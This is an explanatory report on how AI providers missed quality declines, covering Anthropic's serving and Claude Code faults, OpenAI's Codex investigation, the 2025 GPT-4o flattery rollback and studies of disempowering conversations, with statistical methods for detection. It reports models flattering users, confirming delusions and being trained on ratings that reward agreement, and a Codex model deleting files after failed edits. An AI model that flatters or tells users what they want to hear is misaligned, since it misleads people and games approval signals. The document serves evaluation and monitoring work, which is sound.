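Anthropic normally runs benchmarks, safety tests and performance checks before changing its servers, and releases the change to a small group first. It says these steps didn't catch the faults partly because the tests were so noisy that a small real decline looked like chance, and partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. If a stray token breaks a line of code and the model repairs it on the next turn, a benchmark that grades the finished program records a pass, even though the user saw the error and waited for the repair.

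The symptoms were also contradictory because each fault affected different models and platforms at different rates. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service but stayed below 0.0004%, or one request in 250,000, on Google's. A business using Claude through Google could truthfully report that nothing was wrong. Privacy controls also kept engineers from opening many of the conversations that would have helped them investigate.

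Negative reports jumped on 29 August, the day of the load change, but staff didn't immediately connect the two. A release marker on a chart of complaints would have shown that they coincided. But someone would have had to mark a change that everyone considered routine, which is a good reason to generate markers automatically.

### Three changes to Claude Code in spring 2026

In the second episode, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium on 4 March 2026, because the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. According to Anthropic, internal tests had shown slightly worse results and much shorter waits for most tasks at medium effort. Users soon complained that Claude seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting more visible, but most people stayed on medium, and the company restored the higher default on 7 April.

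The tests had measured the loss, but staff misjudged how much users would mind. A slight average loss can also include a large loss on the hardest tasks, and some of the loudest complaints came from engineers doing complex work. Anthropic's statement that it never intentionally degrades its models is hard to reconcile with this change, unless "models" means only the weights.

The second change, on 26 March, was meant to save money and time when a user returned to an old session. After an hour without activity, Claude Code was supposed to delete the model's earlier reasoning once. Because of a bug, it did so again on every later turn, keeping only the latest block of reasoning. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, Claude also lost its reasoning for the current task. It could still see the edits it had made, but increasingly not why it had made them. Anthropic fixed the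 bug on 10 April.

Anthropic's servers store the text of recent requests so that they don't have to process it again for the next one. The bug deleted reasoning on every turn, which changed the text, so the servers had to process it again (a cache miss). Anthropic believes this explains separate complaints that people were reaching their usage limits too soon. An ordinary operational chart showing a rise in cache misses in resumed sessions might have revealed the bug earlier than any test of code quality.

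The third change was the instruction to be brief, which Anthropic added on 16 April and removed on 20 April.

### How internal experiments hid the bug

The bug got past human and automated code review, several kinds of software test and daily use by Anthropic's staff. Many of the staff were using a version of Claude Code for trying out new features instead of the public version, so their experience was weak evidence about what customers were getting.

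Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to find. One changed how the servers queued messages and ran only inside Anthropic. The other changed how Claude Code displayed the model's reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the public version. They took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. On 6 April, four days before the fix, Anthropic was still advising critics to raise the effort setting, according to TechRadar.

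Anthropic called sessions that had been idle for an hour a corner case, but some customers worked mainly in such sessions. The software developer Simon Willison had 11 of them open when he read Anthropic's explanation of the bug, had closed dozens more that week, and estimated that he spent more time in them than in new ones. A test set of only new sessions would never trigger the bug, however many prompts it had. An operator can find such gaps by comparing its tests with production traffic on simple properties, such as session age, before worrying about prompt quality.

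### The 3% drop that the first tests missed

Several weeks of testing had shown no sign of harm from the brevity instruction. During the investigation, Anthropic ran a broader set of tests while removing lines of the system prompt one at a time. One of these tests showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the instruction in its next release.

A company that runs many tests should expect a few scores to drop by chance. Two models' scores dropped by the same amount, which makes chance less likely, though the results aren't fully independent because both models answered the same questions. Anthropic hasn't published the size of either test set. The first may have been too small to show a 3% drop, or it may not have contained the kind of task that the instruction harmed.

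Size is the easier problem to fix. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) describes a test developed at Amazon to do this. Like Kaplan's comparisons, the test is paired, but it looks only at prompts where one version passed and the other failed. If nothing has changed, these flips should be equally likely in either direction. Suppose that out of 1,000 prompts, the new version fails 65 that the old one passed and passes 35 that the old one failed. Accuracy has fallen by 3 percentage points. If there were no real decline, the chance of a split at least that bad would be about 0.2%.

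In an example from Kübler and colleagues, where about half of the answers are correct and a tenth flip between versions, pairing the results by prompt cuts the variance to a fifth. A drop of 3 points then reaches three standard errors with 1,000 prompts instead of 5,000. In their experiments, they could use this method to attribute drops as small as 0.3% to real declines. They also recommend removing prompts that are unlikely to flip, and found a way to cut one large set of exam questions by almost half while keeping most of the flips.

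Dropping prompts that never flipped under past changes is risky for a dashboard, because they may flip under the next one. A company should keep the full set and run it less often instead.

### Complaints as evidence

Users noticed both declines before Anthropic's tests detected them, and the company says their reports helped isolate the faults. But it also says that in both cases the first complaints were hard to distinguish from normal variation.

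Suppose people complain about 1% of failed responses and 0.1% of the rest. At the normal failure rate of 10%, they would make 190 complaints per 100,000 responses. When the routing fault affected 0.8% of requests, the number would have risen to 191. At the peak, when the fault affected 16% of requests, it would have reached 219. Because unaffected requests dilute the effect, a total count of complaints is hardly more sensitive to a small fault than the failure rate is, and a viral post can move the count much further.

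Specific complaints are more useful than the total number of complaints. Thai words almost never belong in an English answer about code, so ten reports of them are strong evidence of a fault, even among ten thousand vague complaints. A complaint such as "Claude feels dumber today" could result from any fault or from a run of bad luck. Operators should therefore sort complaints by symptom and chart each symptom separately, with the model, version and server attached where possible.

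Users are also better at noticing a decline than at explaining it. Many suspected that Anthropic was quietly switching to a cheaper model when its servers were busy. Anthropic denies this, and the faults it confirmed had other causes. Log analysis by outsiders made the complaints about Claude Code harder to dismiss, but its explanation of the decline was also doubtful.

Some failures produce few complaints because nobody is watching. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* quotes a user who points out that a drop in quality in an automated pipeline may go unnoticed until several tasks later. People running such pipelines may complain only after the damage has spread, and by then they may not know which step caused it.

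Relying on complaints has drawbacks even when it works. LeadDev's *How Anthropic's silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) criticises Anthropic for taking seven weeks to explain what had happened, during which many users assumed they were doing something wrong. Fortune (2026) reports that several users said they had cancelled their subscriptions. Anthropic published its explanation on 23 April, three days after removing the last of the three changes.

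### OpenAI's investigation of Codex

Complaints about a model don't always have a single cause. In autumn 2025, users said that OpenAI's Codex had become worse around the launch of the GPT-5-Codex model on 15 September. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) gives the Codex team's account of the investigation that followed. Neither the team's own use of Codex nor its headline metrics had shown a decline.

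OpenAI moved all its staff to the same setup as customers and removed more than 60 internal switches that could make one user's Codex differ from another's. It also changed the feedback command so that engineers could trace a complaint to the exact hardware that served the conversation. A dedicated group then spent a week proposing causes and testing them one by one.

They found no large fault that could explain a steady decline. What they found was a collection of smaller problems:

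- Some older hardware gave slightly worse results in tests. A statistical model of which users came back each hour gave this some support, and OpenAI retired the hardware.
- More sessions were using compaction, and tests confirmed that each extra summary made the results worse.
- When an edit failed, the model sometimes deleted the file and created it again, which was dangerous if something interrupted it halfway.
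- A bug in how the software restricted the model's choice of tokens made it switch languages in mid-sentence. This affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

Users had also connected Codex to more outside tools, so part of the decline may have come from a shift in the traffic mix.

The investigation missed at least one fault. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, johnzfitch reports that a security measure first shipped in Codex on 1 October 2025 had been deleting settings that tell other programs where to find their software libraries. Most users were unaffected, but for some scientific and graphics-chip work, programs silently fell back to much slower methods. In johnzfitch's test, a calculation that should have taken 0.24 seconds took 2.7. johnzfitch reported the cause on 8 January 2026, and OpenAI merged a fix the next day.

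OpenAI's October tests covered every version of Codex from 0.40 onwards, including 0.43, which introduced the fault. They didn't detect it, presumably because the test machines didn't depend on the deleted settings. OpenAI also checked for slow responses and found that latency had improved overall, even though some users' calculations now ran eleven times slower. Its conclusion that there was no large fault may well have been true for Codex as a whole, though not for those users.

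### Anthropic's promised changes

After each episode, Anthropic said what it would do differently. Most of the promises answer a specific failure.

| What went wrong | Promised change |
|---|---|
| **September 2025** | |
| Tests were too noisy to separate working servers from faulty ones | More sensitive tests |
| Tests missed a fault in live routing | Continuous quality tests on the production servers |
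| Foreign characters appeared in answers | A check for unexpected characters before each deployment |
| Engineers couldn't easily investigate complaints | Debugging tools that preserve users' privacy |
| **April 2026** | |
| Staff used a different build | More staff on the exact public build |
| Code review missed the reasoning bug | A better review tool that can see related code |
| The first tests missed the effect of the brevity instruction | Broad tests on each model for every change to the system prompt, and removal of lines one at a time |
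| Changes that traded quality for speed or length caused harm before anyone noticed | Longer trial periods, more tests and gradual release |

The faults of spring 2026 partly tested the first set of promises. Anthropic says it could immediately confirm that its API and servers were unaffected, which it had been unable to do the previous August. If so, the new server tests probably helped. But this time the faults were in the harness, which those tests didn't cover, and complaints again came in before Anthropic found the cause.

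A more favourable case occurred between the two episodes. A member of the Claude Code team wrote on the discussion site Hacker News that a harness fault introduced on 26 January 2026 was gone by 28 January, "as soon as we found it." Two days is fast, but he didn't say whether a test or a customer had found it.

The second set of promises has gaps. Having more staff on the public build would have helped less than it seems, because the display experiment hid the reasoning bug there too. OpenAI went further by moving all its staff to the public build. Tests of system prompt changes wouldn't have caught the bug either, since it was in the program's code. The improved review tool might have caught it. Opus 4.7 found the bug when Anthropic later gave it the faulty change and the related code, but Opus 4.6 didn't. However, this was only one bug, which the engineers already knew about, and they didn't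 report how often the tool raises false alarms.

Accounts differ on whether Anthropic fully removed the brevity instruction. InfoQ cites a Reddit user who found wording about being "short and concise" still in the system prompt after 20 April and got better results by countering it. That wording differs from the word limits Anthropic said it had removed, so both accounts could be true.

Independent trackers can't yet show whether the service has become more reliable. Marginlab, for example, runs 50 coding tasks a day through Claude Code. According to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, the score has to change by about 13.8 percentage points in a single day to be statistically significant, or by 2.3 points over 1,400 tasks. In another Hacker News thread, the tracker's creator conceded that the daily figures weren't very useful and said that larger samples would be expensive. A two-day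 fault like the one in January would have had to lower the score by about 10 points to be detectable.

The most careful outside evidence since April comes from NinjaHawk's *We measured Opus 5.5 for 30 days. Here's what we found* (2026). The project began with 2,336 exam and mathematics questions and kept 78 that Opus 5.5 sometimes got right and sometimes wrong. Accuracy was 58.4% in the first ten days, 59.2% in the next ten and 57.1% in the last ten. The smallest change the test could reliably detect was about 6.6 points, so it could easily have missed a 3% drop like the one from the brevity instruction. An audit of 80 questions found eight answer keys that looked wrong and about 30 questions that were ambiguous.

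NinjaHawk also lowered the reasoning effort from high to medium to see whether the test would detect the change. Accuracy fell by 4.2 points, with a standard error of 3.9, so the drop could have been chance. The model wrote 26% fewer tokens, which was a much clearer signal. An outsider who suspects a quiet cut in effort, like the one Claude Code's users experienced in March, should therefore chart output length as well as the score.

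This test was poorly suited to detecting the faults of spring 2026, though. It runs short, separate questions through one fixed version of Claude Code, which is good practice for detecting a change in the model. But it would miss a bug in a newer version of the harness, or one that appears only when somebody returns to a session after a break.

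## High user ratings during a harmful change

Anthropic's tests stayed level while Claude's service was getting worse. OpenAI had a different problem in April 2025, when it released a new version of GPT-4o largely because the people who tried it liked it. The new version flattered users, urged them to act impulsively and reinforced their negative emotions.

### How the update passed its checks

By then OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. For each update, staff often test many small training changes separately and then combine them in one model. With the April update, OpenAI aimed to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. According to OpenAI, each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they may have caused the model to flatter users.

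OpenAI ran four main kinds of check before a launch. The last was an A/B test, in which a small number of users get the new version and the company compares how the two versions perform.

| Check | What it covered | Result for this update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Hands-on testing | Experienced staff talk to the model and judge how it behaves | Some worried about its tone and style, and some said it "felt" slightly off |
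| Safety tests | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus questions on topics such as suicide and health | OpenAI mentions no failure |
| A/B test | Thumbs up and down, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns | Trial users seemed to like it |

None of these checks measured flattery. OpenAI had discussed the risk for a while, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but their work wasn't yet part of the release process. OpenAI had tests for invented facts and deception, but it used them more to track progress than to stop launches, so even a bad flattery score might not have stopped this launch.

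Staff went ahead with the launch because the numbers were good, even though a few expert testers were uneasy. OpenAI now considers that decision a mistake. The testers hadn't identified flattery as the problem, and a company would release very little if it cancelled every launch that made someone uneasy. But it would have been better to delay this one for a few days and find out what the testers had noticed.

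The rollout began on Thursday 24 April. OpenAI expected the change to be subtle and didn't announce it, so users who noticed a difference had little to explain it. Staff watched usage and feedback over the weekend and could see by Sunday that something was wrong. They began the rollback on Monday 28 April. The flattering version was in service for roughly five days.

### Ratings as both reward and metric

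The update added a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that the combined changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It thought the ratings had probably made the shift larger, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Training the same model without the ratings would show how much they contributed, but OpenAI doesn't describe doing so.

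OpenAI then used the same kind of rating to help judge the launch. If users reward agreement, training on their ratings makes a model more agreeable, and this looks like an improvement in an A/B test scored on ratings. A larger trial would have measured more precisely how much users liked the model, but it wouldn't have shown why. Side-by-side preferences probably added little, since they also depend on the user's immediate reaction to an answer.

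The general problem is known as Goodhart's law: a measure becomes less useful once people optimise for it. Suppose 1,000 people ask an assistant whether their business plans are sound. In fact 600 plans are sound and 400 have a serious flaw. Everyone rates the reply. Users give a thumbs up to 90% of replies that approve the plan, 60% of replies that point out a flaw and 20% of garbled replies. The assistant always approves a sound plan unless it garbles the reply. Its maker releases three versions:

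| Version | Garbled replies | Flaws caught, leaving out garbled replies | Thumbs up | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 80% | 74.4% | 82.8% |
| B | 0% | 80% | 80.4% | 92.0% |
| C | 0% | 20% | 87.6% | 68.0% |

Version B fixes the garbled replies, so both ratings and accuracy rise. Ratings are a good guide at this stage because users can see the fault. The company then trains version C on ratings. With no garbled replies left to fix, the easiest way to raise them further is to stop mentioning flaws. Ratings rise by another 7 points while accuracy falls by 24.

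The two releases have similar user ratings, and users' tastes haven't changed either, so the ratings can't be used to distinguish the good release from the bad one. A test with a fixed set of flawed plans would distinguish them immediately.

### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

The GPT-4o episode is a single case, and OpenAI hasn't published the ratings behind it. There is more data on Claude. Sharma and colleagues studied conversations that could disempower people by leading them to form inaccurate beliefs, make value judgements that aren't authentically their own, or act against their values. They could rarely tell from a transcript whether this had happened, so they graded each conversation's *potential* for it as none, mild, moderate or severe.

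The study sampled 1.5 million consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. Claude Haiku 4.5 first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 graded the rest. The table gives the rates of severe cases from Anthropic's summary of the study.

| What the conversation could distort | Example of a severe case | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude confirms a delusion | 1 in 1,300 |
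| Value judgements | The user systematically leaves moral judgements to Claude | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | 1 in 6,000 |

Mild cases were much more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 for each type. Moderate or severe potential for distortion appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software. The researchers also found signs of actual distortion: users seemed to have adopted a false belief in 0.048% of conversations and to have acted against their values in 0.018%. These figures are probably too low, because someone who regrets sending a message that Claude wrote may never come back to say so.

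The rates of severe cases are rough estimates. More than 95% of the judge's grades were within one level of a human's, but this is a lenient standard. A judge that graded every conversation "mild" would be within one level on all but the severe cases. Because severe cases are rare, even a few false alarms can inflate their measured rate. If the judge wrongly graded one conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors would produce about two thirds of the measured severe rate for beliefs. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise.

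Because Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, the rise in moderate and severe cases was measured in a different sample, 563,612 conversations that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Cases also became more common within the riskiest subjects, so a change in the mix of subjects can't fully explain the rise. The rise took several months, which makes it hard to attribute entirely to a new model release.

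Better models may also have changed which conversations people rate. If fewer users have basic failures to report, other conversations make up more of the rated sample, and software's share of rated conversations did fall. The grades for value judgements and actions also depend heavily on what the user does, so those rates could rise because people had come to rely on Claude more, even if Claude's replies had stayed the same.

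### How users rated the affected conversations

Over the same period, the share of ratings that were positive rose from 75.7% to 83.6%. Someone who saw only this figure on a dashboard would have thought the service was steadily improving, although potentially disempowering conversations were becoming more common among those being rated.

Those conversations can't account for most of the rise in approval, because they always made up less than 10% of the sample. Even if they had grown from nothing to 10% and every one had received a thumbs up, approval would have risen by 2.4 points instead of 7.9. Claude had probably become more useful in other ways, and the ratings may have reflected that accurately, but they didn't show the other trend.

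Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion had above-average approval, for all three types of distortion. Approval was below average when users seemed to have acted on Claude's value judgements or scripts. Some users surely do change their minds once they see the consequences, but low ratings are expected in these cases because the researchers identified them partly by expressions of regret. Users who had adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings, perhaps because they had no reason to complain about beliefs they thought were true.

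High ratings could also mean that some of the flagged answers were helpful. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which scores answers and can supply the reward in training. In one of their invented conversations, a parent asks what to do about a toddler who is having a tantrum because the television is off. Both answers advise holding firm. The grader labelled the one that gave direct instructions as disempowering, and accepted the one that added that the parent knew the child best. The preference model scored the direct answer higher (1.25 against 0.56), and many parents would probably prefer it too.

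The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 answers to each of 360 prompts like this one, chosen because they tended to draw out disempowering replies. Picking the answers the preference model scored highest made little difference to the share that were disempowering. This is less worrying than the thumbs ratings suggest, but it also means the preference model did little to discourage the behaviour.

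Ratings come only from people who choose to click a button. Suppose an answer pleases 600 users and makes 400 uneasy. If 5% of the pleased users click thumbs up and 1% of the uneasy ones click thumbs down, there are 30 positive ratings and 4 negative ones. Approval is 88%, although only 60% of users were pleased. People who stay for a hundred messages have probably enjoyed the conversation, which would also raise the ratings of behaviour that builds up slowly.

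Sharma and colleagues also don't know how the same people would have rated a more cautious answer. Their results therefore support the fairly narrow claim that, among people who rate Claude, potentially disempowering conversations get better ratings than average, but they don't show that most users prefer to be disempowered.

### What ratings are good for

Ratings are still worth using. They are easy to collect, start arriving soon after a release, and cover situations that nobody thought to put in a test set. OpenAI says that a thumbs down usually means something went wrong, and its staff were watching user feedback, among other signals, on the weekend before they withdrew the GPT-4o update. Complaints also led Anthropic to find faults in how it was serving its models.

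User ratings work best for faults that users see immediately and dislike, such as a Thai word in an English answer, and work badly for faults that feel pleasant or take weeks to cause trouble. A sharp fall in approval therefore nearly always deserves an investigation, but teams also need to explain a rise before treating it as an improvement.

Breaking ratings down by type of request can help explain a rise. If approval has risen mainly when people ask for opinions on their own writing and plans, and hardly at all for factual questions and code, flattery is a likely cause.

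### Measures to set beside ratings

To test for flattery without relying on user ratings, a tester can give the model the same essay twice, once as the user's own work and once as a stranger's, and compare the marks. The tester can also have a simulated user dispute correct answers without giving a reason, and count how often the model gives in. The company shouldn't use either score as a training reward. If it does, it needs another test to judge the result.

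OpenAI had a model with web access look for factual errors in GPT-5's answers to prompts typical of real conversations. People agreed with this grader on about 75% of the claims they checked. OpenAI examined the disagreements and found that the grader tended to catch more errors than the people did. In OpenAI's chart, 11.6% of responses from GPT-5's faster model contained a major error, compared with 20.6% for GPT-4o, although shorter answers may explain part of the improvement. A factual check won't catch flattery that contains no false claims, such as cheering on someone who is about to quit a job in anger.

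An operator can ask a random sample of users, a week after a conversation, whether they followed the advice and whether they are glad they did. For coding agents, it can check whether the user kept the code. The flattering GPT-4o was in service for only about five days, so this follow-up has to take place during the trial, before the full release. Linking a person's answers to an earlier conversation also requires their consent.

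After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems with personality, reliability, deception and invented facts as grounds for blocking a release, even if A/B tests looked good and the only evidence was qualitative, such as the judgment of expert readers. It also planned an "alpha" phase in which users could volunteer to try new models, though these volunteers may not be typical users.

Experts' unease is easier to act on if somebody turns it into a test. Testers could read 100 pairs of answers from the old and new versions, without knowing which is which, and mark the more flattering one in each pair. If the versions were equally flattering, the chance of testers picking the new one at least 62 times would be only about 1%. The test would take perhaps a day's work, and it would give the people deciding on the launch a number to weigh against the A/B results.

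### Flattery measurements since the rollback

OpenAI built a flattery score for GPT-5 and used it as a reward in training. On a fixed set of prompts that could provoke flattery, the score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's faster model and 0.040 for its reasoning model. The drop is less impressive than it looks, because OpenAI had trained the models to do well on a score of this kind.

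The live trials are better evidence. OpenAI measured drops of 69% and 75% there, close to the 64% drop on the fixed prompts. These measurements would still miss any form of flattery that the judge didn't recognise. The system card doesn't specify whether OpenAI used the same judge for the live sample as for the training reward. If OpenAI did, the live measurements would miss the same forms of flattery as the training reward.

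OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) acknowledges that reducing flattery can lower user satisfaction. A company that judged releases by satisfaction alone would therefore sometimes reject the less flattering model. OpenAI also continued to train one part of the product, the autoswitcher, on how often users prefer each response and when they switch models. The autoswitcher also learns from measured correctness, which should limit the damage if users prefer a wrong answer.

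In October 2025 OpenAI added tests for emotional reliance on ChatGPT. It built the tests around cases its existing models handled poorly, and it cautions that the error rates don't represent average traffic.

A 2026 Anthropic study measured how often Claude flattered people who wanted personal guidance. Anthropic sampled a million Claude conversations from March and April, kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users, and picked out the guidance conversations. A judge looked at whether Claude was willing to push back, held its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit and spoke frankly. According to the passage that Willison (2026) quotes, 9% of guidance conversations contained flattery, but a chart of that average would have hidden the rates of 25% for conversations about relationships and 38% for those about spirituality.

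Anthropic also found that Claude Opus 4.7 flattered users half as often as Opus 4.6 when giving relationship guidance. Anthropic had prepared training data on guidance for Opus 4.7, so a separate test would be useful here too. These rates aren't comparable with OpenAI's, which cover a different mix of conversations and probably use a different definition of flattery.

OpenAI's 2026 system cards put more weight on realistic traffic. OpenAI tried to estimate how often GPT-5.4 Thinking would misbehave by using conversations that resembled recent production traffic, and did the same for GPT-5.5 with forbidden content. Such estimates can still be falsely reassuring about behaviour that users may enjoy. For example, Williams and colleagues' forecast for GPT-5.4 missed the rise in emotional reliance.

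In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI says that it continues to monitor forbidden content after launch, and warns that scores from different cards are generally not comparable. To see whether a model has improved, it is therefore better to use the scores for older models in the newest card's tables than to copy figures from successive cards.
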